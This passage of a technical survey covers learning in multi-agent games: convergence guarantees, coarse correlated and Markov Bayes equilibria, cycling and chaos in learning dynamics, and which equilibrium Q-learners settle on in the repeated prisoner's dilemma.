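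### Markov potential games

Independent learners do much better when their incentives fit together in a particular way. A Markov potential game has a single function $\Phi_s$ of everyone's policies that changes exactly as a player's own value does whenever that player alone changes policy:

$$\Phi_s(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}) - \Phi_s(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) = V_i^{(\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i})}(s) - V_i^{(\pi_i,\,\pi_{-i})}(s)$$

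for every player $i$, every state $s$ and every pair of policies $\pi_i, \pi_i'$. The simplest case is a game in which all players receive the same reward, where the shared value is itself the potential.

The definition implies that the slope of $V_i$ with respect to player $i$'s own policy equals the slope of $\Phi$ in the same direction. So when each player climbs its own value, together they climb $\Phi$, as if one agent controlled all the policies. With small enough steps and accurate slopes, $\Phi$ never falls. Because $\Phi$ is bounded, the players must eventually come close to a point where it is flat in every direction a player can move. The same property that helps the slow player in zero-sum games ensures that no player can gain at such a point even from a large change of policy, so the point is a Nash equilibrium.

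*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos et al., 2022) proves that independent policy gradient reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium of such games in polynomial time, even though each player sees only the state and its own actions and rewards. The paper also shows that a potential in each state's rewards isn't enough to make a game a Markov potential game, because the players' actions also affect which states come next. A Markov potential game may also include states whose rewards are zero-sum.

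A potential measures individual incentives and needn't reflect the players' joint welfare. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma where switching to defection always gains a player exactly 1, the number of defectors is a potential. Gradient ascent takes the players to mutual defection, which has the lowest total payoff. Even when all players share one reward, they can stop at an inferior equilibrium that they could improve on only by changing their policies together. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2022) gives an algorithm for shared-reward games that converges to the best joint policies. It uses Q-learning to evaluate the current policies, revises them on a slower schedule, and doesn't require players to see each other's actions.

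### Why no-regret learning produces a coarse correlated equilibrium

For games with arbitrary rewards, the most general result starts from a modest demand on each learner. Suppose that the game has one state, and let $a_t$ and $b_t$ be the actions in round $t$. Player 1's regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_1(T) = \max_{a'} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[u_1(a',b_t) - u_1(a_t,b_t)\big]$$

This is how much more player 1 would have earned with the best single action, given what player 2 actually did. Now let $\sigma_T(a,b)$ be the fraction of rounds in which the players chose the pair $(a,b)$. Grouping the rounds by pair gives

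$$\frac{R_1(T)}{T} = \max_{a'} \sum_{a,b} \sigma_T(a,b)\big[u_1(a',b) - u_1(a,b)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the most player 1 could gain by opting out when a mediator draws pairs from $\sigma_T$. If every player's average regret falls to zero or below, nobody gains by opting out, and the record of play approaches the set of CCE. The players don't need an actual mediator because their shared history of play correlates their choices.

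The calculation holds $b_t$ fixed, although a real opponent might have reacted to $a'$ in later rounds. This is acceptable here because the CCE condition also holds the opponent's behaviour fixed.

In one simple game, two players choose between the same two actions, and each earns 1 if their choices differ. If they alternated between the actions in step, they would match every time and earn nothing. Either could have earned 1 in half the rounds by never switching, so its average regret would be 1/2, and two no-regret learners therefore can't remain in that pattern.

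Hedge, a common no-regret rule, gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with the total payoff the action would have earned so far, and plays actions in proportion to their weights. Yorulmaz and Basar (2025) note in *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* that rules of this kind keep average regret to the order of $1/\sqrt{T}$ against any opponent, so the record of play is that close to a CCE. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average strategies are then also close to a Nash equilibrium. Both guarantees apply to averages over time, and the players' current strategies may never settle.

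### What goes wrong with many states

Suppose player 1 has defected for 1,000 rounds of the remembered prisoner's dilemma against a learning opponent, and we want to know whether Win-Stay-Lose-Shift would have earned more. Cooperating in round 1 would have led to a different state in round 2, but the record contains only the opponent's action in the state the players actually reached. Cooperating would also have changed the opponent's rewards, hence its Q-table, and perhaps its whole policy by round 500. We can't reconstruct the missing rewards without a model of how the opponent learns.

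So the one-state argument no longer works, because it relied on reusing the opponent's recorded actions. D'Andrea and Light say it is an open question whether decentralised learners can achieve vanishing regret against fixed alternative policies when play continues without restarts and each player sees only part of what happens. For games that restart, they cite results by Foster and colleagues that independent no-regret learning of this kind is computationally and statistically hard.

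### V-learning and faster rates

One way to avoid the problem is to divide the game into episodes of $H$ rounds, let policies depend on the round number, and work backwards from the last round, as when computing a time-varying CCE.

V-learning, which Jin, Liu and colleagues introduced in a paper of that name, does this while the players are still learning the game. Each player runs a separate no-regret learner for every combination of state and round number, and keeps an estimate $V_h(s)$ of what it will earn from round $h$ onwards. After acting, the player adds its reward to $V_{h+1}(s')$, its estimate for the next state, then gives the sum to the no-regret learner and moves $V_h(s)$ towards that sum. At the $t$-th visit to a state, the step size is $(H+1)/(H+t)$. For $H=10$ and $t=100$ that is 0.1, ten times the weight an ordinary average would give the newest observation. The larger steps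 let the player discard early estimates, which relied on inaccurate values for later rounds.

In V-learning, each player needs only the state and its own actions and rewards, not a table of joint actions. This greatly reduces the data needed when there are many players. Ten players with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions, and a method that estimates the game separately for each joint action needs data in proportion to that number. Chen and colleagues call this problem the curse of multi-agency. For V-learning the corresponding factor is ten, the size of the largest single action set, although its data requirement grows faster than necessary with $H$. The data requirement of Q-FTRL, another method that Chen and colleagues describe, grows more slowly with $H$ and has a factor of 100, the sum of the sizes of the ten action sets, but Q-FTRL needs a simulator that can start from any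 state and joint action.

The resulting CCE combines policies from different training rounds and is not any single policy the players used during training. Yorulmaz and Basar describe the usual procedure for playing it. The players jointly draw the number of a past training round and use their policies from that round for the first step. At each later step, they draw again from the rounds up to the one they last drew. Their actions are correlated because they all use the same draws, so they still need a shared source of randomness after training to play the equilibrium.

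Yorulmaz and Basar also improve the convergence rate. The $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate allows for a worst-case opponent, but an opponent running a similar algorithm changes its play gradually. An "optimistic" learner exploits this by using the last round's payoffs to predict the next round's. In Markov games, the best earlier bound on the gain from leaving the CCE was of order $(\log T)^5/T$. Yorulmaz and Basar reduce it to $(\log T)/T$ by also shrinking a learner's step size when all its actions look much worse than its recent play.

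Because the constants in Yorulmaz and Basar's formula are large, it guarantees a gap below 0.1 only after about 136 million iterations, even for a game with two players, two actions and two rounds. This still improves on the previous guarantee, which didn't apply at all until more than three billion iterations. In simulations of nine random games of this size, the gap shrank at the predicted rate. The proof assumes that each player can obtain the exact expected reward and next-state probabilities for each of its actions against the others' current policies. Yorulmaz and Basar leave the case where players must estimate these from experience to future work.

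### Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium

D'Andrea and Light use the Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium (MBCCE) to describe what can be guaranteed about the learners' own behaviour without restarting the game every $H$ rounds or assembling a new policy afterwards.

Imagine a lottery over policy profiles, where a profile $\Pi$ contains one stationary policy for each player. A mediator draws a profile, and then a state $s$ with the frequency at which play under $\Pi$ visits it. The players see the state but not the profile. They may infer something about the profile from the state, since some profiles visit it more often than others, and this inference explains the word "Bayes". The mediator then recommends an action to each player, drawn from $\Pi$. Before hearing the recommendation, a player may opt out and take a fixed action $b_i$ instead, for this round only. From the next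 state on, everyone follows $\Pi$. The lottery is an MBCCE if nobody gains by opting out in any state that occurs with positive probability:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\Pi\mid s}\Big[\,Q_i^{\Pi}\big(s,(b_i,a_{-i})\big) - V_i^{\Pi}(s)\,\Big] \le 0 \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and action } b_i$$

In a game with one state, this is the ordinary CCE. If the lottery always draws the same profile and every state occurs, it is a Markov perfect equilibrium.

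The matching notion of regret avoids the missing history by asking a smaller question. At each visit to a state, it compares the player's current policy with a fixed action taken once, and works out what would follow as if everyone's current policies were frozen from then on. Write $A_i(\Pi_t; s, a')$ for the gain from that one change under the profile $\Pi_t$ in use at time $t$. Adaptive Markov coarse regret, or AMCR, is

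$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{s}\sum_{i} \Big(\max_{a'} \sum_{t\,:\,s_t = s} A_i(\Pi_t; s, a')\Big)_{+}$$

where the subscript means that negative totals count as zero. If AMCR goes to zero, then under the learning schemes that D'Andrea and Light study, the long-run record of states and profiles approaches the set of MBCCE.

A learner can achieve this if it has low regret at each state when it scores actions by its own value estimates, and if those estimates are accurate for the policies currently in use. D'Andrea and Light prove that AMCR differs from the average state-by-state regret by at most $2N$ times the average estimation error, where $N$ is the number of players.

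They then show that two standard designs meet both requirements in any finite discounted game. The actor-critic algorithm learns from one unbroken run of play. Each player has a critic that estimates values and an actor for each state, which can be Hedge or another no-regret rule. The critic takes larger steps than the actor, so its estimates can catch up with the changing policies. Each player must see the state, everyone's actions and its own reward, and it must keep exploring at a slowly declining rate. Random play must also be able to lead from any state to any other.

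Guaranteed convergence is slow. AMCR falls at least as fast as $T^{-r}$ for any $r$ below $1/[2N(d+1)+4]$, where $d$ is the largest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. For the two-player investment game, $r$ must be below 1/12, so halving the bound takes more than 4,000 times as much play. Regret may fall much faster in practice, since this is only an upper bound.

The other algorithm is a projected policy gradient, much like the one that Leonardos and colleagues studied. Each player keeps its policy fixed for an episode of random length, then raises the probabilities of the actions it took in proportion to the episode's total reward. The projection step then adjusts the resulting numbers so that they are valid probabilities again. Each player needs to observe only the state and its own actions and rewards. AMCR falls at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the number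 of episodes, so eight times as many episodes halve the bound. Learners of this kind approach a Nash equilibrium in potential games and the set of MBCCE in every other finite game.

### The investment game again

Where the older concepts allow only three pairs of investment probabilities in the low state, MBCCE allows a whole region around them.

For example, suppose that in half of the visits to the low state player 1 invests with probability 2/3 and player 2 never invests, and that in the other half the roles are reversed. On average, each player invests a third of the time. If player 1 always invested, it would gain 1/26 in the first half and lose 1/26 in the second, so it would be no better off overall. If it never invested, it would be worse off. No fixed action therefore beats what player 1 is doing. The mixture is an MBCCE, although neither half is an equilibrium by itself.

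If both players have the same average investment probability, it can be anywhere from 1/3 to 12/17 (about 0.71). In the mixture with role reversal, each player averages about 0.96 from the low state. In a mixture at the top of the range, where both players invest in 7/17 of the visits and only one invests in the rest, each player averages about 1.47. All three Markov perfect equilibria average 1.25 per player.

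Narrowing the range requires stronger assumptions about the learners. D'Andrea and Light prove a converse, that for every MBCCE there are algorithms with vanishing regret at each state and accurate value estimates whose long-run play converges to it. They design these algorithms to reach a given MBCCE, and the players may agree in advance which policies to use. So the theorem doesn't show that ordinary actor-critic learners would reach every MBCCE, and a particular algorithm may well end up in a small part of the set.

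### How much the weaker guarantee rules out

An MBCCE forecast excludes behaviour in which a player keeps missing out on a better fixed action in a state it visits often. It doesn't predict which MBCCE the learners will approach or whether their policies will stop changing. D'Andrea and Light show that if the policies converge and the players keep visiting every state for a positive share of the time, the limit is a Markov perfect equilibrium. They don't show that the policies will converge.

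The test also leaves out alternatives that depend on timing. In the role-reversal mixture, a player that noticed which half it was in would gain by always investing while it was the investor. And because the comparison holds everyone's current policies fixed, it leaves out how an action affects what the other learners learn. A player could accept a small loss now to instill a habit in its opponent that it can exploit later, and AMCR would include only the loss.

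The prediction is more precise in some large games. When the next state depends on an average of many players' actions, as congestion depends on the routes that drivers choose, one player has little effect on the future, so it matters less which policies will follow. D'Andrea and Light show that the record of actions in such games is close to a stationary CCE, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ if all players carry equal weight. The hardness results concern games where a single player can strongly influence the next state, so they don't conflict with this result.

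The table lists the main guarantees. "Own feedback" means the state and the player's own actions and rewards.

| Game class | Algorithm | Guarantee | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player zero-sum | Minimax-Q | Q-values converge to the correct table | State, both players' actions, own reward |
| Two-player zero-sum | Policy gradient at two speeds | Slow player's past policies are near-optimal on average, in polynomial time | Own feedback |
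| General rewards, with a shared optimum or saddle point at every stage of learning | Nash-Q | Q-values converge to those of a Nash equilibrium | State, everyone's actions and rewards |
| Markov potential | Independent policy gradient | Approximate Nash equilibrium, in polynomial time | Own feedback |
| One state, any rewards | Hedge and other no-regret rules | Record of play approaches CCE at rate $1/\sqrt{T}$ | Payoff that each action would have earned |
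| Episodes of fixed length, any rewards | V-learning | Time-varying CCE, in polynomial time | Own feedback, plus shared random draws to play the result |
| Episodes of fixed length, any rewards | Optimistic learning with adaptive steps | Time-varying CCE at rate $(\log T)/T$ | Exact expected rewards and transitions, plus shared random draws to play the result |
| Any finite discounted game | No-regret actor-critic | Record of play approaches MBCCE, at a slow polynomial rate | State, everyone's actions, own reward |
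| Any finite discounted game, in episodes | Projected policy gradient | Record of play approaches MBCCE, at the inverse cube root of the number of episodes | Own feedback |

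## Why do some learners never settle?

In matching pennies, one of the simplest zero-sum games, two learners that each follow their own rewards move further from equilibrium at every step, even while their average play stays close to it. So we can't infer how the policies themselves behave from a guarantee about average play.

### Matching pennies

Each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. In the only equilibrium, both show heads half the time. If player 1 shows heads with probability $\tfrac12 + x$ and player 2 with probability $\tfrac12 + y$, player 1's expected payoff is $4xy$ and player 2's is $-4xy$.

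Under gradient ascent, each player follows the slope of its own payoff, which is $4y$ for player 1 and $-4x$ for player 2. With step size $\eta$ and simultaneous updates,

$$x \leftarrow x + 4\eta y, \qquad y \leftarrow y - 4\eta x$$

If player 2 favours heads, player 1 shifts towards heads. This gives player 2 a reason to shift towards tails, player 1 follows, and so on. The players circle the equilibrium, and squaring and adding the two updates shows that the circle grows:

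$$(x + 4\eta y)^2 + (y - 4\eta x)^2 = (1 + 16\eta^2)(x^2 + y^2)$$

At $\eta = 0.05$, the squared distance grows by 4% per step, so the distance doubles in about 35 steps, a little longer than one full turn. Suppose the players start at $x = 0.1$ and $y = 0$. After 85 steps, player 1 shows heads with probability 0.25 and player 2 with probability 0.96. An opponent that always showed heads would win 0.93 per round from player 2. The next update would push player 2's probability above 1, so the algorithm cuts it back, and from then on the players circle near the extremes.

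Their average play is much closer to equilibrium. Each change in $x$ equals $4\eta$ times the current $y$, so adding up $T$ updates gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} y_t = \frac{x_T - x_0}{4\eta T}$$

Since $x$ can't change by more than 1 in total, the average of $y$ must shrink as $T$ grows, at least until the algorithm starts cutting probabilities back. Over the first 86 rounds, the players' average probabilities of heads are 0.47 and 0.48.

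Time-average convergence does not imply last-iterate convergence, because the average of past policies can approach equilibrium while the policies in use move away from it. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) cites results in which play diverges, repeats itself or is chaotic despite strong time-average guarantees. The average is enough for computing an equilibrium, but an opponent faces the current policy.

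Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't reverse it. If the step size falls as $0.05/t$, the distance from equilibrium grows by only 3% in total, and the first full turn takes about 25 trillion steps. A researcher who stopped after a million steps would see two policies that hardly change and might conclude that the policies had converged, though the pair would be slightly further from equilibrium than at the start.

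### Optimistic updates

The spiral grows because each player responds to where the other is now, and by the time it has moved, the other has moved too. An optimistic learner extrapolates from the last two gradients, using twice the current one minus the previous one:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 4\eta\,(2y_t - y_{t-1}), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - 4\eta\,(2x_t - x_{t-1})$$

If player 2's probability of heads has been falling, player 1 acts as if it had already fallen one step further. The players still circle the equilibrium, but each step now points slightly inwards. At a step size of $\eta = 0.05$, their squared distance from the equilibrium soon shrinks by about 4.2% per step, so the distance halves about every 33 steps. Above a step size of about 0.144, the optimistic players also diverge.

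The extragradient method is similar. Each player takes a trial step, measures the slope there, and uses that slope to move from its original position. Milionis and colleagues note that both methods provably converge in zero-sum games, but not in games in general.

### Shapley's game

In 1964, Shapley showed that outside zero-sum games, even average play can fail to settle. He studied fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to how often the opponent has used each action so far. *Fictitious play in 3 × 3 games* (van Strien and Sparrow, 2011) describes his game as one in which player A wants to copy player B, and player B wants to be one action ahead of A.

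Suppose two players each choose one of three actions arranged in a circle. Player A earns 1 if it matches B's action, player B earns 1 if its action is one step ahead of A's, and each earns 0 otherwise. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action with equal probability and earn 1/3 on average. Under fictitious play, they can instead cycle through the action pairs 1-1, 1-2, 2-2, 2-3, 3-3 and 3-1 (A's action first), then return to 1-1. At 1-1, B wants to move ahead to 2, which makes A want to copy it, and the same pattern continues around the circle.

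The players stay at each pair longer than at the one before, because a longer history takes more rounds to outweigh. With these payoffs, each stay is eventually about 1.47 times as long as the last. When such a stay ends, it makes up almost a third of all play so far, so the averages keep moving too. Exactly one player succeeds in every round of the cycle, so together they earn 1 per round, more than the 2/3 they would earn at the equilibrium.

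Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, prove that a cycle is stable under the continuous-time version of fictitious play exactly when it is stable under the replicator dynamic, the continuous-time version of Hedge. No-regret learners can therefore keep cycling too, with a record of play that approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria without settling on any one of them. Biggar and Papadimitriou also explain why average play converges in matching pennies. Its cycle has four pairs of actions, and the average over a stable four-pair cycle converges to a Nash equilibrium. They cite a proof by Krishna and Sjöström that the average doesn't converge on longer cycles in two-player games with an equilibrium that uses every action.

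Fictitious play does converge in some games, despite Shapley's example. Foster and Young, in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, note that these include zero-sum games and two-player games in which each player has two actions. They also give coordination games in which it fails, although players do learn to coordinate if they eventually forget old rounds and sometimes act at random.

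### Players who don't know each other's payoffs

Gradient ascent and fictitious play do not use the opponent's payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call such rules uncoupled and prove that none guarantees convergence to a Nash equilibrium in every game, or even in every game with only one equilibrium. The proof covers smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time, where each player's adjustment depends only on all players' current mixed strategies and that player's own payoffs.

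Matching pennies shows why the missing information matters. When player 2 shows heads half the time, player 1 earns zero on average whatever it does, so its own payoffs give it no reason to return to showing heads half the time. One half is player 1's equilibrium probability only because it makes player 2 indifferent between heads and tails, and the probability that does this depends on player 2's payoffs.

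The theorem doesn't exclude convergence in particular classes of games, and it doesn't cover rules with memory, such as optimistic updates, which use the previous gradient. Hart and Mas-Colell's later paper, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006), shows that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can be guaranteed to eventually reach a pure Nash equilibrium, in which nobody randomises, if the game has one. Simpler rules can't guarantee this in every such game. But according to *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023), one simple rule does so in all but an exponentially small fraction of games that have a pure equilibrium and enough players.

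### The impossibility theorem

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, prove that even players who know each other's payoffs cannot converge in every game, if convergence is strictly defined. They assume that the current mixed strategies determine the next ones continuously and without randomness, and that players at a Nash equilibrium stay there. They also require a measure of progress that falls whenever the players are not at an equilibrium and has the same value throughout any connected set of equilibria.

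The counterexample is a game with three actions per player whose equilibria form a closed loop. If every starting point led to the loop in the required way, the learning rule would squeeze the whole space of strategies into a thin ring around the loop. No continuous motion can do this, because the ring has a hole and the space of strategies doesn't, so some starting points must fail to converge.

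Equilibria form a loop only by numerical coincidence. Almost all games are nondegenerate, which means, roughly, that they lack such coincidences and have only isolated equilibria. In those games, the trivial rule of picking one equilibrium and moving straight towards it meets the definition, but someone must first find the equilibrium, which is a PPAD-hard problem. The rule also takes everyone to an equilibrium in the loop game, but it fails the definition there because some paths begin right beside one equilibrium on the loop and end at another, so no measure of progress can have the same value at both ends and still fall along the way.

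The obstacle remains even if players only have to reach an approximate equilibrium. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Milionis and colleagues extend the result to errors of up to about 0.09 and to a range of games around the original one. This version applies only if players stop at every approximate equilibrium. The theorem doesn't cover random rules. Players who keep jumping to random strategies will eventually land arbitrarily close to an equilibrium, though this could take exponentially long. For players with memory, the theorem holds only under further assumptions, and Milionis and colleagues leave for future work exactly how far it applies to optimistic updates.

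Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, argue that computation is the real barrier. They conjecture that if some rule had easily computed steps and reached a Nash equilibrium from every starting point in every game, every problem in PPAD would have a fast algorithm. This is hard to prove because the rule might need exponentially many steps, and simulating it would then be too slow. So far, they have proved the conjecture's consequence for one family of rules and a similar hardness result for another. They also show that the usual proof method, which treats the rule as a black box, probably can't settle the general case.

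### When Q-values don't contain the policy

A single learner with a correct Q-table can read its best policy from the table. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) shows that in games with changing states, this can be impossible with two players, even if they never act at the same time.

The example is the two-state game mentioned earlier, whose only stationary equilibrium requires randomising. Player 1 controls state 1 and player 2 controls state 2. In each state, the player in control either keeps the game there or sends it to the other state. The discount factor is 3/4.

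| State and action | Reward to player 1 | Reward to player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 |
| State 1, player 1 sends | 0 | 3 |
| State 2, player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 |
| State 2, player 2 sends | 0 | 0 |

If player 1 sends, player 2 prefers to send. Player 1 then prefers to keep, which makes player 2 prefer to keep too. Player 1 then prefers to send again. In the stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12.

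At this equilibrium, each player's Q-value is 4 for both keeping and sending. Each player is therefore willing to randomise, but nothing in the Q-table determines with what probability. Suppose we raise player 1's reward by 0.25 in two cases, when player 1 sends and when player 2 keeps. Both players' equilibrium Q-values stay the same, but player 2's equilibrium probability of sending rises from 5/12 to 1/2. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that for every game of this type, there is another with the same equilibrium Q-values but different equilibrium probabilities.

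So no method that derives its policy from Q-values alone can find the stationary equilibrium in every Markov game, however accurate its Q-values are. This argument doesn't rule out methods that also store the value of each state, or actor-critic learners, which store their policies separately. But it doesn't show that actor-critic learners converge.

Zinkevich and colleagues repeatedly updated the values anyway, as in the Bellman equation, with each state's controller choosing its best action. Starting from zero in the example, the choices soon repeat every five passes: both players keep for two passes, then only player 1 sends, then both send, then only player 2 sends. These five pairs of choices, played in reverse order, form a cyclic equilibrium, in which the players follow a fixed sequence of policies by a shared clock and neither can gain by departing from it at any stage.

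In randomly generated games where the players take turns, this procedure settled 99.99% of the time into a cycle of at most 100 steps, counting a constant policy as a cycle of length one. It found constant policies much less often when the players moved at the same time. In 26% of those games with ten states and three actions, none of the tested methods converged to a constant policy. These are calculations with known rules, so they don't show how often independent learners would cycle.

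Sometimes the only equilibrium is a cycle. Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze (1997), in *Cyclic Markov Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, give a three-player example. The example uses long-run average rewards, so it doesn't conflict with Fink's proof that a stationary equilibrium always exists when rewards are discounted.

### Chaotic learning

Learners may also follow chaotic paths, which never repeat exactly and in which tiny differences in the starting point grow until long-range prediction is impossible. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer found such paths in 2002 for two reinforcement learners playing zero-sum rock-paper-scissors. *Stochastic Evolution Dynamic of the Rock–Scissors–Paper Game* reports that whether the path was simple or complicated depended on where the learners started.

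*Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (2025) explains that the players' average payoffs approach the value of the game despite this chaos. Each path stays at a constant distance from equilibrium, by a suitable measure, and keeps returning close to its start. The same paper describes a worse kind of chaos, in which learners with largely shared interests and fixed step sizes persistently fail to coordinate and earn less than they would at equilibrium.

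Convergence may become rarer as the number of players grows. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) studied learners in games with random payoffs and found stable points, cycles and chaos. For games with many actions, they calculated that the range of learning parameters that leads to a stable point shrinks to nothing as the number of players goes to infinity.

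### Recent guarantees for the policies in use

Two results from September and October 2026 guarantee last-iterate convergence in zero-sum Markov games. Both use regularisation, which penalises a player for relying too heavily on a few actions. In matching pennies, the penalty gives player 1 an incentive to return to a probability of one half that doesn't depend on what player 2 does. In other games it also shifts the point where learning stops, so the penalty must be small by the end.

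In *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, Zhang (2026) assumes that two players see only the state and their own actions and payoffs, and learn from one unbroken run. The total that the players could gain by switching policies falls at rate $t^{-1/4}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving that total takes about 16 times as many rounds, whereas under the best earlier guarantee for these conditions it took more than 500 times as many. This rate may be close to the best possible, since Zhang cites a matching lower bound for one-state games when error is measured in the mean-square sense.

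The bound applies only when both players run Zhang's algorithm and play can get from any state to any other within a bounded expected time, whatever policies they use. It contains a factor of $(1-\gamma)^{-9/4}$, about 178 at a discount factor of 0.9, so it guarantees little until play has gone on for a very long time.

*Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (Ma, 2026) covers games with many players, provided that each player's reward is a sum of pairwise interactions, all rewards add up to zero and the game has a fixed length. Its method combines regularisation with optimistic updates. The number of iterations needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ grows roughly in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, so halving the error takes about twice as many. But the players must know the full rules of the game and reveal their policies to each other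 after every update. Neither result applies to two competing sellers, because their interests aren't exactly opposed.

### Snapshots of a cycle

Suppose a researcher examines the last few steps of an 85-step run of the two matching-pennies learners. At step 75, player 2 shows tails 84% of the time, and player 1, which wants to match, has shifted to tails as well. By step 85, player 2 shows heads 96% of the time, while player 1 still shows tails 75% of the time and loses about 0.47 per round. Each player only followed the slope of its own payoff, and neither algorithm predicts what the other player will do, but to the researcher it would look as if player 2 lured player 1 into a habit and then exploited it.

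Player 2's policy, frozen at step 85, shows heads 96% of the time indefinitely. It contains no switch from tails to heads, so the apparent trick must have come from the learning process. But a single frozen copy is misleading, because a copy from ten steps earlier would have favoured tails. To tell a stable strategy from a moment in a cycle, the researcher needs copies from across at least one full cycle.

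Averages can hide the cycle completely. *A Simple Test of Learning Theory* reports experiments in which people repeatedly played one of two three-action games with the same partner. In one game, theory predicted that learning would move away from equilibrium if payoffs were high enough. Average play was close to equilibrium in every version of the experiment, even though the data contained strong cycles.

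## Which equilibrium do learners settle on when there are several?

All three symmetric equilibria of the remembered prisoner's dilemma exist at a discount factor of 0.9. Which equilibrium two learners reach depends on their initial values, how they explore, and how their learning rule updates those values from experience.

### Starting values

If the players never explore, their starting Q-tables determine everything that follows. The set of starting Q-tables that lead to a given outcome is that outcome's basin of attraction. In *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand and colleagues map part of the basin of Win-Stay-Lose-Shift. They assume self-play, which here means that both players read their actions from one shared Q-table.

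Suppose the players have just defected, the shared table initially favours defection in every state, and the learning rate is 0.1. The entry for defecting starts at 20 after mutual defection and at 28 after mutual cooperation. With the usual payoffs, the outcome depends on the two entries for cooperating.

| Cooperating after DD starts at | Cooperating after CC starts at | Where the players end up |
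|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | Cooperating in every round |
| 9 | 25 | Defecting in every round |
| 15 | 18 | Alternating between mutual cooperation and mutual defection |

In the first row, both players defect and earn 1 per round, so the entry for defecting after DD falls from 20 towards 10. After 69 rounds it drops below 15, and both players cooperate for the first time. Defecting has the higher entry after CC, so for a few rounds they alternate. Alternating is worth only about 19.5, counted from a round of defection, so that entry falls too. After the third defection it is below 25, and the players cooperate from then on. In the second row, the entry for defecting after DD never falls below 10, so the players never cooperate. In the third row, the entry for defecting after CC levels off at 19.5, above 18, so the players alternate forever.

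Bertrand and colleagues prove that this works in general. With these payoffs, their theorem requires the entry for cooperating after DD to start between 10 and 19.5, and the entry for cooperating after CC to start between 19.5 and 30. The entry for cooperating after CC must also start above the entry for defecting after DD.

Because the players share a table and both look up the same state after DD or CC, they choose the same action, so without exploration they never reach DC or CD. They would defect in those two states only because the table started that way. The final policy, Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, therefore retaliates against a defection even though the players never learned to retaliate.

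The theorem is weaker when the players explore. If the exploration and learning rates are small enough, the players very probably reach either Win-Stay-Lose-Shift or the alternating policy, in a number of rounds inversely proportional to the learning rate. The proof relies on exploratory moves being too rare in that time to change the table much, so it doesn't show how long the players will keep cooperating. In simulations of 2,000 rounds with slightly different payoffs, no run with an exploration rate of 0.2 ended in cooperation.

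In self-play, both learners share one Q-table, which two rival firms wouldn't do. Bertrand and colleagues call self-play the major limitation of their analysis. They cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn in which learners with separate tables kept switching policies but played Win-Stay-Lose-Shift most of the time.

### When exploration never stops

With constant exploration, the players can leave any equilibrium they reach, so the basin of attraction they start in no longer determines which equilibrium they play in the long run. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore measure occupation time, the share of rounds that the players spend in each pair of policies. Each player in their study has its own Q-table.

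Meylahn and Schäfer predict which pair dominates from the gap between the two actions' Q-values in each state. The players leave an equilibrium when chance events reverse the order of the two values in some state. This is most likely in the state with the smallest gap, so an equilibrium should last longer if its smallest gap is larger.

Write $T$ for the temptation payoff, $R$ for the payoff from mutual cooperation, $P$ for the payoff from mutual defection, and $S$ for what a lone cooperator gets. Ignoring exploration, the smallest leads are

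$$\text{Win-Stay-Lose-Shift: } \gamma(R-P) - (T-R), \qquad \text{All-Defect: } P - S$$

All-Defect and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift are both equilibria when $R=3$, $P=1$, $S=0$, $\gamma=0.9$ and the temptation payoff $T$ is either 4 or 3.5. A strategy's lead in a state is how much more its chosen action is worth in the long run than the alternative. With $T=4$, the smallest lead is 0.8 for Win-Stay-Lose-Shift and 1.0 for All-Defect, so learners should mostly settle on defection. Lowering $T$ to 3.5 raises the smallest lead for Win-Stay-Lose-Shift to 1.3 and leaves All-Defect's unchanged, so they should mostly settle on cooperation instead.

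Including an exploration rate $\varepsilon$, the two leads are equal at a discount factor of

$$\gamma_c = \frac{2(T+P-R-S)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,[\,2(R-P) + \varepsilon(P+S-R-T)\,]}$$

and Meylahn and Schäfer predict that cooperation dominates above it. Without exploration, $\gamma_c$ is 1 when the temptation payoff is 4, so no amount of patience is enough. When the temptation payoff is 3.5, $\gamma_c$ is 0.75. But exploration makes cooperation more fragile. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the boundary for the lower temptation payoff rises to about 0.97, and the prediction at 0.9 goes back to defection. The reversal in the example holds only for exploration rates below about 0.07.

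This is consistent with the self-play result. The players in the first row of the table cooperate forever with a temptation payoff of 4 because they never explore, so nothing can push them out of cooperation.

### What is proved and what is not

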